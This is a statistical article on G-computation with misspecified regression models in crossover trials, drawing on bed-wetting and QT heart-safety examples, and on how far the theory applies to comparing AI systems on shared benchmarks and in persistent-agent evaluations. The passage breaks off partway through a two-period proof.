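# G-computation with misspecified working models in crossover trials, and whether it carries over to comparing AI systems

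## Crossover comparisons and the causal effect they estimate

In a crossover trial, every participant receives several treatments one after another, in random order. The design is attractive because it lets researchers compare treatments within the same person. Medical researchers use it mostly for chronic conditions such as asthma and migraine, which drugs relieve but do not cure. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (Koner, 2024) traces the design to agricultural experiments of the mid-nineteenth century.

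People who evaluate AI systems now similarly give two systems the same tasks, score the results and fit a regression to the scores. *FORCE-Bench* (Pauli, Panda and colleagues, 2026) put 251 corporate finance questions to Microsoft's own finance agent and to general-purpose agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A language model graded the answers on scales from 0 to 1, and the Microsoft agent averaged 0.80 against 0.67 for its closest competitor. To judge whether such gaps are larger than chance would produce, the team fitted a regression that assumes scores scatter around their means in a bell curve of constant width. This assumption cannot be literally true, because on one type of task every system scored between 0.99 and 1.00 for citing its sources, which leaves almost no room for scatter, while on another type the averages ran from 0.36 to 0.88.

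In crossover drug trials, a regression can misdescribe the data and still give an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect. Madsen, Scheike and Pipper (2022) proved this for a broad class of regressions in *Unbiased and Efficient Estimation of Causal Treatment Effects in Cross-over Trials*. The proof relies on assumptions, some of which drug trials meet more easily than evaluations comparing two AI systems do.

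### Two treatments in two orders

The simplest crossover design has two treatments, A and B, and two periods. A unit is whatever receives the treatments in turn, such as a patient, a task or a user. A period is one slot in a unit's sequence, with one treatment and one recorded outcome. The investigator randomises each unit to the sequence AB or BA.

Giving everyone A and then B would be simpler, but Mellors (2014) points out in *Analysis of AB/BA Crossover Trials with Missing Data* that A might then look better merely because it came first, or because some outside influence changed everyone's readings between the two periods. A shift like this, which would occur whatever the treatment, is called a period effect. In a headache trial, for example, a change in the weather between the two fortnights could cause one.

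Carryover is a separate problem in which an earlier period's treatment affects a later period's outcome. Investigators try to prevent it with a washout, a gap between periods that lets the first treatment wear off. In the pain trial that Mellors analyses, patients took one painkiller for six weeks, paused for two weeks, then took the other for six. The investigators used only the pain scores from the last two weeks of each treatment period. Madsen and colleagues consider drugs that may affect heart rhythm, for which a typical washout lasts five half-lives.

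Waiting between treatments does not always remove the effect of the first one. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2023) discusses an HIV-prevention trial in which young women switched between a monthly vaginal ring and a daily pill. Someone used to the ring, which needs no attention for a month, may find daily pills a burden and skip them. The first treatment has then changed a habit, which does not wear off at a predictable rate as a drug does.

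If there is no carryover, four averages describe the AB/BA design. Let α be the mean outcome under B in period 1, Δ the effect of A relative to B, and β the period effect. The textbook chapter *Crossover trials* illustrates these averages with a trial on 29 children who wet the bed. Treatment A was a drug and treatment B was a placebo. Each lasted 14 days, and the outcome was the number of dry nights.

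| | Sequence AB (17 children) | Sequence BA (12 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | α + Δ (observed: 8.12) | α (observed: 7.67) |
| Period 2 | α + β (observed: 5.29) | α + Δ + β (observed: 8.92) |

Some children have far more dry nights than others on any treatment, but subtracting each child's second outcome from the first removes the child's own level, which enters both. The difference has mean Δ − β in sequence AB and −Δ − β in sequence BA. Subtracting the BA mean from the AB mean cancels the period effect β and leaves 2Δ. With the observed means, the estimate of Δ is half of 2.82 − (−1.25), or 2.04 extra dry nights per fortnight.

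Averaging every child's "drug minus placebo" without regard to order gives 2.17. This average weights the two sequences by their size, so it includes part of the period effect, −β × (17 − 12)/29. The estimated period effect is −0.79 nights, so this part is about 0.14, which accounts for the whole difference between the two estimates. Groups are often unequal even when they were planned to be equal, because people drop out. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), a crossover experiment on annotators working with and without AI help, 34 people started each sequence, but only 27 and 24 came back after the 28-day washout.

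Comparing units with themselves can make estimates much more precise. Shi and Ye show that, in a simple case with equal variances, a crossover trial needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many units as a trial that gives each unit only one treatment, where ρ is the share of outcome variance that comes from lasting differences between units. In the bed-wetting data, ρ is about 0.6, so the crossover needs roughly a fifth as many children, although it measures each child twice.

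### An effect defined without a model

So far, Δ has appeared only in a table that assumes the treatment adds the same amount in both periods. To judge whether an analysis estimates the effect correctly even when its model is wrong, we need a definition of the effect that does not come from the model.

A unit's potential outcome is the outcome it would have in a period under a given treatment or sequence of treatments, whether or not it receives them. In the two-period setting of *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (Jiang and Ding, 2025), each unit has six potential outcomes if treatments do not affect outcomes in earlier periods. Two are in the first period, Y₁(A) and Y₁(B), and four are in the second, Y₂(AA), Y₂(AB), Y₂(BA) and Y₂(BB). For a unit that receives A then B, we observe Y₁(A) and Y₂(AB) but not the other four. In an AB/BA trial, we do not observe Y₂(AA) or Y₂(BB) for any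 unit.

No carryover means that the second outcome depends only on the second treatment. Then Y₂(AA) = Y₂(BA), written Y₂(A), and Y₂(AB) = Y₂(BB), written Y₂(B). A washout period makes this assumption more plausible but does not guarantee it.

The estimand is the quantity the experiment is meant to estimate. ICH, the international council that harmonises rules for drug trials, describes it in its training material as a summary of what the outcomes would be "in the same patients under different treatment conditions". Shi and Ye choose the average of θ₁ and θ₂, the mean differences between the potential outcomes under A and under B in periods 1 and 2, respectively.

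They also prove that the half-difference from the bed-wetting example is unbiased for this estimand. If β is the mean change from period 1 to period 2 that would occur under B, then the outcome under A minus the outcome under B has mean θ₁ − β for units in sequence AB and θ₂ + β for units in sequence BA. Averaging these two means cancels β and leaves (θ₁ + θ₂)/2. The proof uses random assignment to the sequences and the absence of carryover. It does not assume a normal distribution or the same effect in both periods.

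Among the children in the table, the drug group exceeded the placebo group by 0.45 nights in the first fortnight and by 3.62 in the second, and 2.04 is the average of the two. With 29 children, the discrepancy may well be due to chance, but if the drug did work better in the second fortnight, 2.04 would still estimate a well-defined quantity. Madsen and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the average effect is the same in all periods, so they can speak of a single treatment effect.

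Older practice was to define the effect as a regression coefficient. Jiang and Ding object that this coefficient has a causal meaning only if the regression is correct. They still use the regression, but only to compute an estimate of the effect.

### Working models and how they go wrong

The regression that analysts of crossover trials usually fit is a linear mixed model. For the bed-wetting trial it reads:

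dry nights = α + Δ (if on the drug) + β (if in period 2) + child's own level + remaining noise

The model is called "mixed" because it combines fixed coefficients, here α, Δ and β, with random effects. The child's own level is a random effect, which means the model treats it as a draw from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width instead of a separate coefficient for each child. Both of a child's outcomes share this draw, so the model implies that they are correlated. The correlation pattern a model assumes among a unit's outcomes is called its working covariance.

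A working model is a regression that an analyst fits to compute an estimate, without claiming that the model is true. It is misspecified if it does not match how the data arise. The bed-wetting model is misspecified because dry nights are whole numbers from 0 to 14, while a bell curve gives some probability to 15 nights and to 6.3. Yet the model's estimate of the drug effect is 2.04, identical to the half-difference, whose justification does not assume a bell curve.

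An estimator can "survive" misspecification by remaining unbiased or by remaining consistent. It is unbiased if it is right on average over repetitions of the experiment, and consistent if it converges to the right value as the number of units grows. If tasks are drawn at random, the score on the first task alone is an unbiased estimator of the mean score, but it is not consistent, because drawing more tasks never improves it. The sample mean plus 1/n, where n is the number of tasks, is consistent but biased for every n. The shortcut that ignored the order of treatments is neither unbiased nor consistent if there is a period effect and the groups stay split in a 17 to 12 ratio as more children join.

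### Two ways to set up the comparison with AI systems

In an AI evaluation, the competing systems correspond to the treatments. The counterpart of the patient depends on the experiment, and two arrangements need to be discussed separately. No published study appears to apply the theorem of Madsen and colleagues to either one, so the correspondence below relies on matching definitions and has no proof specific to AI.

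When the task is the unit, each system works on every task and starts fresh each time, with no memory of other tasks and no files left by another system. This reset serves as the washout, and in principle it can be complete. If it is, the order of the runs doesn't matter, and an evaluator sees outcomes under both A and B for the same task from the same starting point, which no drug trial can offer. But each outcome is only one draw, since a language model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt.

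Most benchmarks, including FORCE-Bench, resemble this arrangement. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives another example, in which six small open models answer the same 1,497 multiple-choice questions. The analysis uses a linear mixed model with a random effect for each question's difficulty. Adding this effect to one for subject area lowered the standard error of a difference between two language models from 0.0157 to 0.0130, close to the 0.0128 from direct pairing.

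The reason is the same as with the children. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains it in terms of covariance. Two models' scores on the same question tend to rise and fall together, and subtracting one from the other removes the part they share. Because each answer is either right or wrong, the linear model is again only an approximation, and Mandujano Reyes advises checking its tests against methods designed for binary data.

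When the unit is a user, code base or agent, it persists across tasks, and successive tasks are its periods. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026) describes an AB/BA experiment in which developers judged security warnings with one tool and then with another. Because each period also brings new work, the experimenters crossed the order of the tools with two sets of code snippets, producing four sequences. Each tool was used with each set equally often, and each set appeared equally often in each period.

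Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) used a simpler design in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*. Thirty-four students, in two groups matched on proficiency, looked for flaws in software requirements with and without ChatGPT. All of them inspected the same document in the first session and a different one in the second, so any difference in difficulty between the documents is part of the period effect, which the AB/BA comparison can cancel.

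It has more difficulty with another of their findings, that students generally did better the second time but improved less if they had started with ChatGPT. The first condition thus seems to have affected what students brought to the second session, which is carryover in the behavioural sense of Shi and Ye. Experimenters often leave this possibility aside. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how users change as they gain experience of the algorithm.

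A persistent AI agent can carry over even more, and more literally. The context is everything present at the start of a period other than the assigned system: conversation history, stored notes, files and the state of a code base. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks in fresh sessions and in long sessions of up to 40 tasks, where the agent kept its conversation and files. Two of their three leading models scored about as well either way, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 percentage points lower on average in the long sessions. All three worked differently in the long sessions and wrote 20 to 60% less output. In one long session, an agent wrote a script for fetching contacts that mistakenly stopped after 130 records, then reused it in later tasks.

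Froger and colleagues kept one model throughout each session, so their experiment is not a crossover comparison of systems. In a crossover, if system A wrote the faulty script in period 1 and system B inherited it in period 2, A's mistake would lower B's score, and an analyst who assumed no carryover would attribute the drop to B. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) studies this kind of handover, in which a new model takes over an agent partway through its sessions.

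Random order is easy to arrange in both set-ups. A complete reset is realistic in the first, but in the second it may erase what the evaluator wants to study, because people use persistent agents for their memory. The theorem of Madsen and colleagues assumes that the washout removes any carryover, and it also places conditions on the working model and its covariance. Whether the theorem supports a comparison of AI systems depends on which of these assumptions make a wrong model harmless and which of them the comparison satisfies.

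## G-computation and why a wrong model can give a right answer in a randomised comparison

The theorem of Madsen and colleagues concerns units that receive several treatments, but it is easier to see why a wrong model can be harmless when each unit receives only one. Some units then get A, the others get B, and nobody observes how a unit would have done under the treatment it did not get. G-computation fills this gap with predictions from a regression:

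1. Fit a working model that predicts the outcome from the treatment and from covariates, which are characteristics of the unit recorded before treatment.
2. Use the fitted model to predict every unit's outcome twice, once under A and once under B, whichever treatment the unit actually received.
3. Average the differences between the two predictions.

If Zᵢ stands for the covariates of unit i and m(A, Zᵢ) for its predicted outcome under A, the estimate from n units is

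Δ̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [m(A, Zᵢ) − m(B, Zᵢ)]

James Robins introduced G-computation in *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (1986). As Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014) recount in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, he was a physician who came to causal inference by testifying in workers' compensation cases about whether chemicals at work had probably caused a death. His formula covers treatments that change over time. With a single treatment, it is equivalent to standardisation, an older technique. The same idea appeared in education research as early as 1941, according to *The Generalized Oaxaca-Blinder Estimator* (Guo and Basse, 2020).

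### Eight queries and a wrong model

Suppose a company receives eight user queries, picks four at random for system A and sends the rest to system B. It scores each answer from 0 to 100 and rates each query's difficulty as 0 (easy), 1 (medium) or 2 (hard). In this invented example, A would score 90 on any easy query, 80 on any medium one and 40 on any hard one. B would score 80, 70 and 30. A is therefore better by 10 points on every query, but the analyst does not know this and fits the following model by least squares:

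score = α + Δ (if system A) + b × difficulty

The model is misspecified. It assumes that each step in difficulty costs the same number of points, while in truth the first step costs 10 and the second costs 40. For one possible random assignment, the fitted values are α = 83.75, Δ = 10 and b = −25, which give these predictions:

| Query | Difficulty | System used | Score | Predicted under A | Predicted under B | Score minus prediction for the system used |
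|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 90 | 93.75 | 83.75 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 1 | A | 80 | 68.75 | 58.75 | +11.25 |
| 3 | 2 | A | 40 | 43.75 | 33.75 | −3.75 |
| 4 | 2 | A | 40 | 43.75 | 33.75 | −3.75 |
| 5 | 0 | B | 80 | 93.75 | 83.75 | −3.75 |
| 6 | 0 | B | 80 | 93.75 | 83.75 | −3.75 |
| 7 | 1 | B | 70 | 68.75 | 58.75 | +11.25 |
| 8 | 2 | B | 30 | 43.75 | 33.75 | −3.75 |
| Average | 1 | | | 68.75 | 58.75 | 0 |

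Every prediction is wrong, but their averages differ by 10, the true effect. The raw difference in mean scores is 62.5 − 65 = −2.5, because A happened to get two of the three hard queries.

Matching the true value exactly is partly luck. Of the 70 ways to choose four queries out of eight, 40 give a g-computation estimate of exactly 10, and the other 30 give estimates from −1.25 to 21.25. Over all 70, both the g-computation estimates and the raw differences average 10, but the standard deviation is 6.0 for g-computation and 17.1 for the raw differences. The model has the wrong shape but still reflects that harder queries get lower scores, which is enough to remove most of the noise.

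### Why the wrong model does no harm

The last column of the table contains the residuals, the observed scores minus the predicted ones. They sum to zero among the four queries that A answered, and also among the four that B answered. This is true of any model with an intercept and a treatment term that is fitted by least squares, because these two terms allow the predictions for each arm to shift up or down separately. If the predictions for A's queries were too low on average, raising them all by the same amount would reduce the squared error, so the model would not be the least-squares fit.

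The average prediction within an arm therefore equals the average outcome in that arm, whether or not the model is true. Write Ȳ(A) for the mean outcome in arm A, and M(A, all) and M(A, arm) for the average prediction under A over all units and over the units in arm A. Since M(A, arm) = Ȳ(A), we can write

M(A, all) = Ȳ(A) + [M(A, all) − M(A, arm)]

and likewise for B. Subtracting one from the other gives

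Δ̂ = Ȳ(A) − Ȳ(B) + [M(A, all) − M(A, arm)] − [M(B, all) − M(B, arm)]

The estimate is thus the raw difference in means plus a correction. In the table, A's queries have an average difficulty of 1.25, compared with 1 for all eight queries. The model's predicted score falls by 25 points per step of difficulty, so the correction raises A's mean by 6.25. B's queries were easier than average by the same amount, so the correction lowers B's mean by 6.25. The estimate is −2.5 + 6.25 + 6.25 = 10.

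The argument so far has used only the way least squares fits the model. The next step uses randomisation, which makes each arm a random sample of all the units. For any prediction rule fixed in advance, the average prediction in an arm therefore equals the average prediction for all units, on average over repeated randomisations. So the correction has mean zero even if the rule predicts badly, and adding it to the raw difference, which is unbiased, introduces no bias.

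Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, explains this with an example from survey sampling. A researcher wants the average area of the leaves on a plant. Weighing leaves is quick but measuring their area is slow, so the researcher weighs them all and measures a random few. If the measured leaves are lighter than average, it makes sense to adjust their mean area upwards. The adjustment does not require area to be exactly proportional to weight, because the measured leaves are a random sample.

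In practice, the analyst fits the regression to the same outcomes, so the correction can have a small nonzero mean in small experiments. Lin shows that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, much faster than the standard error, which shrinks as 1/√n. As n grows, the fitted coefficients approach fixed values and the arms become alike in their covariates, so the correction tends to zero and the estimate is consistent. In the eight-query example the bias is exactly zero, because every assignment has a counterpart in which A and B swap queries and the error changes sign.

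Because any prediction rule can be used, a covariate can itself be another model's prediction. *Powering RCTs for marginal effects with GLMs using prognostic score adjustment* (2025) trains a model on historical control patients and enters its predictions as a covariate in the analysis of a new trial. Someone evaluating AI systems could similarly use earlier systems' results to predict each task's difficulty. Bad predictions would make the estimate somewhat less precise, but in a large randomised comparison they would not bias it.

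### Which models qualify

The statistician David Freedman did much to make researchers wary of regression in experiments. In two 2008 papers, which Lin summarises, Freedman showed that adjusting for covariates by least squares can make estimates less precise, that the usual standard errors can be wrong, and that the estimates are biased in small samples. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes a warning from one of the abstracts that "almost anything can happen". But another of Freedman's papers, *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* (2008), proves that G-computation from a wrong logistic regression is consistent.

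Logistic regression models pass/fail outcomes. It assumes that the effects of treatment and covariates add up on the scale of the log odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. Using this scale keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. Freedman's proof works like the argument above. The equations used to fit the coefficients make the average predicted probability in each arm equal to that arm's observed success rate, and randomisation makes the arms alike in their covariates and potential outcomes.

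Freedman also simulated 1,000 experiments on 5,000 subjects, with outcomes that did not follow a logistic model. The treatment helped about a quarter of the subjects, harmed about one in 32 and made no difference to the rest. The true difference in log odds between treating everyone and treating no one was 0.939. G-computation, which averaged the predicted probabilities before taking log odds, gave 0.937 on average, while the treatment coefficient in the regression averaged 1.134. The coefficient differs from 0.939 partly because it describes subjects with the same covariate value, while 0.939 describes the whole population. On the log odds scale, these two quantities differ even when the model is right. Analysts therefore need to average the predictions, not just read off the coefficient, to benefit from the robustness.

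The proof extends to a whole family of regressions. A generalised linear model applies a transformation, its link function, to the expected outcome and assumes that the transformed value is a sum of treatment and covariate terms. For each common type of outcome there is a "canonical" link: no transformation for ordinary linear regression, log odds for logistic regression, and the logarithm for Poisson regression, which is for counts. With a canonical link, as Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Robust Score Test in G-computation for Covariate Adjustment*, maximum likelihood yields coefficients that satisfy

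Σᵢ Xᵢ (Yᵢ − mᵢ) = 0

for every term X in the model, where Yᵢ is the observed outcome and mᵢ the prediction for it. If X is the intercept, this says that all residuals sum to zero. If X is 1 for units in arm A and 0 for the others, it says that the residuals in arm A sum to zero, and those in arm B must then do so too.

Guo and Basse call this property "prediction unbiasedness". Other regressions can lack it, including the mixed models that analysts use for repeated pass/fail outcomes. Probit regression, a close relative of logistic regression, lacks it because its equations contain weighted rather than plain sums of residuals. Freedman calculated that G-computation from a wrong probit model is inconsistent, although the error was small. Guo and Basse's remedy is to add the average residual in each arm to all predictions under that arm's treatment. The adjusted predictions have the property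 by construction, but for a pass/fail outcome some of them may fall below 0 or above 1.

A model that fits better still gives more precise estimates. Guo and Basse took 336 yearly counts of traffic deaths in American states and randomly assigned a fictional safety programme to half of them, repeating the assignment 50,000 times. Poisson regression gave confidence intervals about 45% shorter than linear regression did. But simulations in *No-harm calibration for generalized Oaxaca-Blinder estimators* (2020) show that common nonlinear models can do much worse than the raw difference in means unless the analyst adds a calibration step.

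### Analysis of covariance

In the eight-query table, the prediction under A exceeds the prediction under B by 10 in every row. The difference is constant like this in any linear model without interactions, which are terms that let the treatment effect vary with the covariates. The predicted difference for every unit is then the treatment coefficient, so G-computation, which averages these differences, returns that coefficient. This is the estimate from analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which trial statisticians used long before anyone called it G-computation. Rosenblum and van der Laan (2010), in *Simple, Efficient Estimators of Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials*, proved a similar result for counts. The treatment coefficient in a Poisson regression without interactions is itself an asymptotically unbiased estimate of the log of the ratio between the two average rates, however wrong the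 model is.

With interactions, the predicted difference varies from unit to unit, so the averaging matters. The simplest way to include all interactions is to fit a separate regression in each arm. Lin proved that in large samples this version is never less precise than the raw difference in means, which answered Freedman's concern about precision. Without interactions, adjustment can still reduce precision if the arms differ in size. In one of Lin's simulations, with 750 of 1,000 subjects in one arm, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.093 for the raw difference, 0.171 for ANCOVA and 0.081 with interactions. ANCOVA did worse because it uses one slope for both arms. The larger arm mostly determines that slope, but the smaller arm needs the larger correction. With equal arms, the resulting errors in the two arms cancel, and the standard deviation was 0.047 with or without interactions,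 against 0.053 for the raw difference.

Lin chose the data for this simulation to be unfavourable to linear regression, with outcomes that curve steeply and a treatment effect that depends strongly on the covariate. Even so, the estimated bias never exceeded 0.006, although the wrong model made the estimates noisier in some designs.

### The equivalence with targeted maximum likelihood

Targeted maximum likelihood is a general method that starts with any outcome regression, even a wrong one, and corrects its predictions to better estimate the effect. For a difference in means, the correction uses a variable H, which equals 1/P(A) for units that received A and −1/P(B) for units that received B. P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of receiving each treatment for a unit like this one. The analyst regresses the residuals on H, without an intercept, to obtain a coefficient ε. The analyst then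 adds ε/P(A) to each prediction under A, subtracts ε/P(B) from each prediction under B, and averages the differences as before.

In the eight-query experiment both probabilities are one half, so H is 2 for every query that went to A and −2 for every query that went to B. The residuals already sum to zero in each arm, so they have no association with H. This makes ε = 0, which leaves the predictions unchanged, and targeted maximum likelihood gives the same answer as G-computation. Moore and van der Laan (2007), in *Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Trials with Binary Outcomes*, derived this equivalence for logistic regression. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency and Power in Small Rare-Disease Trials*, set it out for canonical-link models in general. The equivalence requires all units to have the same known probability of receiving A. If the analyst instead estimates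 the probabilities from the covariates, the two methods can give different answers.

The equivalence also explains why the wrong model is harmless. Targeted maximum likelihood is "doubly robust", meaning it is consistent if either the outcome regression or the treatment probabilities are correct. The experimenter sets these probabilities in a randomised experiment and so knows them. If the working model is also correct, the estimate is as precise in large samples as any regular estimator can be without further assumptions. Zhou and colleagues note that the US drug regulator's 2023 guidance describes G-computation as a reliable method for estimating average effects in trials.

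### The same model on routed queries

Companies often have large logs of queries that a router assigned to different models without randomisation. Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that sending harder queries to the larger model can make that model look worse than it is. They want to estimate the average outcome if all queries had gone to the same model, which is 68.75 for A and 58.75 for B in the eight-query example.

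Suppose a router had assigned the eight queries instead of chance, sending the three hard ones to A and the other five to B. A scores 40 three times. B scores 80 on its three easy queries and 70 on its two medium ones. The same regression now gives α = 80, b = −10 and Δ = −20. Every residual is zero, but the regression puts A 20 points behind B when A is actually 10 points ahead. B lost only 10 points between easy and medium queries, so the model predicts that it would lose another 10 on hard ones and score 60, when it would actually score 30.

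The zero-residual step of the argument still holds here, but the randomisation step fails because A's queries are no longer a random sample of all queries. The raw difference in means is 40 − 76 = −36, which is 46 points below the true effect, and the wrong model corrects for only 16 of those points. Under this router, the required correction stays at 46 points however many queries are logged, whereas in a randomised experiment it would shrink towards zero as queries accumulate, and it would matter less and less whether the model got it right.

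The problem can remain even with some overlap between the systems. If the router sends 90% of hard queries and 10% of all others to A, the regression estimate converges to about 0.6 points, which would make the two systems look almost equal. But the overlap makes a repair possible. An analyst could estimate a separate level for each degree of difficulty, which makes the model correct in this example. If the analyst knows the router's probabilities, targeted maximum likelihood also recovers the 10 points, even with the wrong regression. H now varies within each arm. Among queries that went to A, it is 1/0.9 for a hard query and 10 for an easy one. The residuals are associated with H, so ε is no longer zero and the targeting step changes the estimate.

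Neither repair works for the router that sent every hard query to A, because its log has no data on how B handles them. Both repairs also need a record of whatever the router based its choices on. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are a sufficient record in practice.

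## The theorem for crossover trials

When each unit receives one treatment, a wrong regression does no harm because its residuals sum to zero in each arm and randomisation makes the arms alike. In a crossover trial every unit receives every treatment, and analysts usually fit mixed models, which weight a unit's residuals according to an assumed correlation between them. Madsen and colleagues proved that, for a large class of mixed models, the residuals under each treatment still sum to zero after this weighting. Madsen writes in the doctoral thesis *Innovative statistical methods for assessing post approval drug safety* (2023) that the result surprised the team. The thesis contains a revised version of the paper, which the team submitted to the *Biometrical Journal* in 2022.

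### Trials of heart safety

The paper concerns "thorough QT" trials, which regulators require to check that a new drug does not disturb the heart's rhythm. On an electrocardiogram, the QT interval runs from the start of a heartbeat's Q wave to the end of its T wave. It measures how long the heart takes to recover electrically before the next beat. A longer interval is associated with a higher risk of torsades de pointes, a dangerous rhythm disturbance.

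The interval also lengthens when the heart beats slowly, so analysts convert each reading to a standard rate, typically one beat per second, and call the result QTc. The common Fridericia correction divides the QT interval by the cube root of the time between beats, in seconds. A reading of 360 milliseconds (ms) with 0.8 seconds between beats becomes 360/0.928, or 388 ms.

Healthy volunteers take each treatment in random order, with a washout in between. The treatments include a placebo and a positive control, a drug known to lengthen QTc slightly, which shows whether the trial can detect such an effect. Staff measure QTc just before each dose, as a baseline for that period, and then several times over the following hours. To pass, the new drug must show an effect below a threshold, such as 10 ms, at every measurement after the dose.

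Each volunteer thus supplies several baselines and many outcomes, and statisticians have long disagreed about how to model them, especially the baselines. The theorem implies that many of the disputed choices do not risk bias, so precision is the main reason to prefer one model to another.

### The assumptions

The first assumption is that each volunteer's treatment sequence is assigned at random, with every treatment equally likely to be given in every period. The treatment in a period is then independent of the volunteer's baselines and of any period effect.

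The second is the absence of carryover. Madsen and colleagues express it with a causal diagram in which the outcomes of a period depend on three things: the treatment in that period, the volunteer's traits that last throughout the trial, and traits that last only for that period. The diagram has no arrows from earlier treatments to later outcomes or baselines, and none from a baseline to the outcomes that follow it. A high baseline does not cause a high reading four hours later, but it helps to predict the reading because the same traits affect both.

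The third assumption is that the average effect is the same in all periods:

E[Yₚ(z) − Yₚ(0)] has the same value for every period p,

where z is the treatment of interest and 0 the placebo. This still allows period effects, since readings may drift upwards during the trial as long as they drift equally under both treatments. It also allows the drug to affect some volunteers more than others. If it fails, the estimators below are unbiased for the average of the period-specific effects, the quantity that Shi and Ye chose as their estimand for two periods. The third assumption therefore determines what the estimate means, and its failure does not make the estimate wrong for that average.

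An analyst who wants the effect in one period can fit the working model to all the data and then average the predictions for that period only. Madsen and colleagues justify this with a different assumption, that the outcome has the same distribution in every period given the covariates and the treatment.

The paper also treats the volunteers as independent draws from a larger population. Jiang and Ding instead adopt a design-based framework, in which randomisation justifies the inference. The causal and sampling assumptions don't require a bell curve, a straight-line relationship or a pattern of correlation, which are all part of the working model.

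### Three estimators

The setting is a trial with n volunteers, P periods and P treatments, including the placebo, analyzed at one measurement time, such as four hours after the dose.

The simple difference is the average of each volunteer's outcome on the drug minus their outcome on placebo. Randomisation makes it unbiased, but it doesn't use the baselines.

G-computation now averages the predicted differences over periods as well as volunteers. If mₚ(z, Xᵢₚ) is the prediction for volunteer i in period p under treatment z, and Xᵢₚ stands for covariates such as the baseline, the estimate is

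(1/nP) Σᵢ Σₚ [mₚ(z, Xᵢₚ) − mₚ(0, Xᵢₚ)]

The augmented estimator starts from the simple difference and uses the same predictions to correct it for chance imbalances. Let Iᵢₚ(z) be 1 if volunteer i received z in period p and 0 otherwise. The augmented estimator is the simple difference minus

(1/n) Σᵢ Σₚ [(Iᵢₚ(z) − 1/P) mₚ(z, Xᵢₚ) − (Iᵢₚ(0) − 1/P) mₚ(0, Xᵢₚ)]

Each treatment has probability 1/P in each period, so Iᵢₚ(z) − 1/P averages zero over repeated randomisations, whatever the covariates are. The correction therefore has mean zero for any predictions fixed in advance, as it does with one treatment per unit. The same qualification as in that case applies when the coefficients are estimated from the same data.

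The augmented estimator is thus safe by construction, while G-computation looks as if it depends on the model. But rearranging the terms shows how close they are:

augmented estimator = G-computation + (1/n) × (sum of residuals on the drug − sum of residuals on placebo)

If the residuals sum to zero under each treatment, the two estimators are identical, and G-computation inherits the robustness of the augmented estimator.

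Suppose four volunteers take a drug and a placebo, two in each order. In this invented example, a volunteer with a baseline of 400, 410 or 420 ms would later have a QTc of 400, 402 or 412 ms on placebo, and the drug adds 8 ms. The analyst fits the model

QTc = α + Δ (if on the drug) + b × baseline

with a random effect for each volunteer. The straight line is wrong, because the first 10 ms of baseline add 2 ms to the outcome and the next 10 ms add 10. In this example the fit gives b = 0.6 and Δ = 8, however large the random effects are.

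| Volunteer | Baseline before drug | QTc on drug | Residual on drug | Baseline before placebo | QTc on placebo | Residual on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 410 | 410 | −3 | 400 | 400 | +1 |
| 2 | 420 | 420 | +1 | 410 | 402 | −3 |
| 3 | 400 | 408 | +1 | 400 | 400 | +1 |
| 4 | 420 | 420 | +1 | 420 | 412 | +1 |
| Average | 412.5 | 414.5 | 0 | 407.5 | 403.5 | 0 |

The simple difference is 414.5 − 403.5 = 11 ms. By chance, the baselines before the drug were 5 ms higher on average than those before the placebo. At 0.6 ms per ms of baseline, this accounts for 3 ms of the difference, so the augmented estimator gives 8 ms. G-computation must also give 8 ms, because the residuals sum to zero in both columns. Both estimates equal the true effect exactly, but only by luck, because the numbers are symmetric.

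The correction of 0.14 nights in the bed-wetting trial is of the same kind, but it adjusts for an imbalance between periods instead of baselines.

### When G-computation and the augmented estimator coincide

The theorem applies to working models whose coefficients come from least squares weighted by the inverse of the working covariance. These include linear mixed models fitted by maximum likelihood or restricted maximum likelihood. The theorem also has three main conditions.

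1. The working model contains a separate treatment effect for each measurement time.
2. Every unit receives each treatment exactly once.
3. The working covariance consists of one block A for outcomes within the same period and one block B for outcomes in any two different periods.

For three periods, the third condition means that the covariance matrix looks like this:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
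|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | A | B | B |
| Period 2 | B | A | B |
| Period 3 | B | B | A |

With five measurements per period, A and B are 5 × 5 matrices. With a single measurement, A is a variance and B a covariance, and statisticians call the pattern compound symmetry. The matrix A − B must also have an inverse. For a single measurement, this rules out only a working model in which a unit's outcomes are perfectly correlated.

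The first condition is needed because the residuals must sum to zero at every measurement time, not just over all times together. In the trial that Madsen and colleagues reanalysed, the positive control lengthened QTc by about 1 ms after half an hour and by about 8 ms after four hours. A model with one effect for all times would give an estimate in between, too high at half an hour and too low at four hours.

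### The proof for two periods

This example has two treatments, A and B, and two periods with one measurement in each. The working model assumes variance a for every outcome and covariance b between a unit's two outcomes. The inverse of this covariance matrix has c = a/(a² − b²) on the diagonal and d = −b/(a² − b²) off the diagonal.

Weighted least squares yields one equation for each term in the model. If the term takes the values x₁ and x₂ in a unit's two periods, and the residuals are r₁ and r₂, the unit contributes

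x₁(c r₁ + d r₂) + x₂(d r₁ + c r₂)

and the contributions of all units must sum to zero. Write S(A) for the sum of all residuals under treatment A and S(B) for the sum under treatment B.

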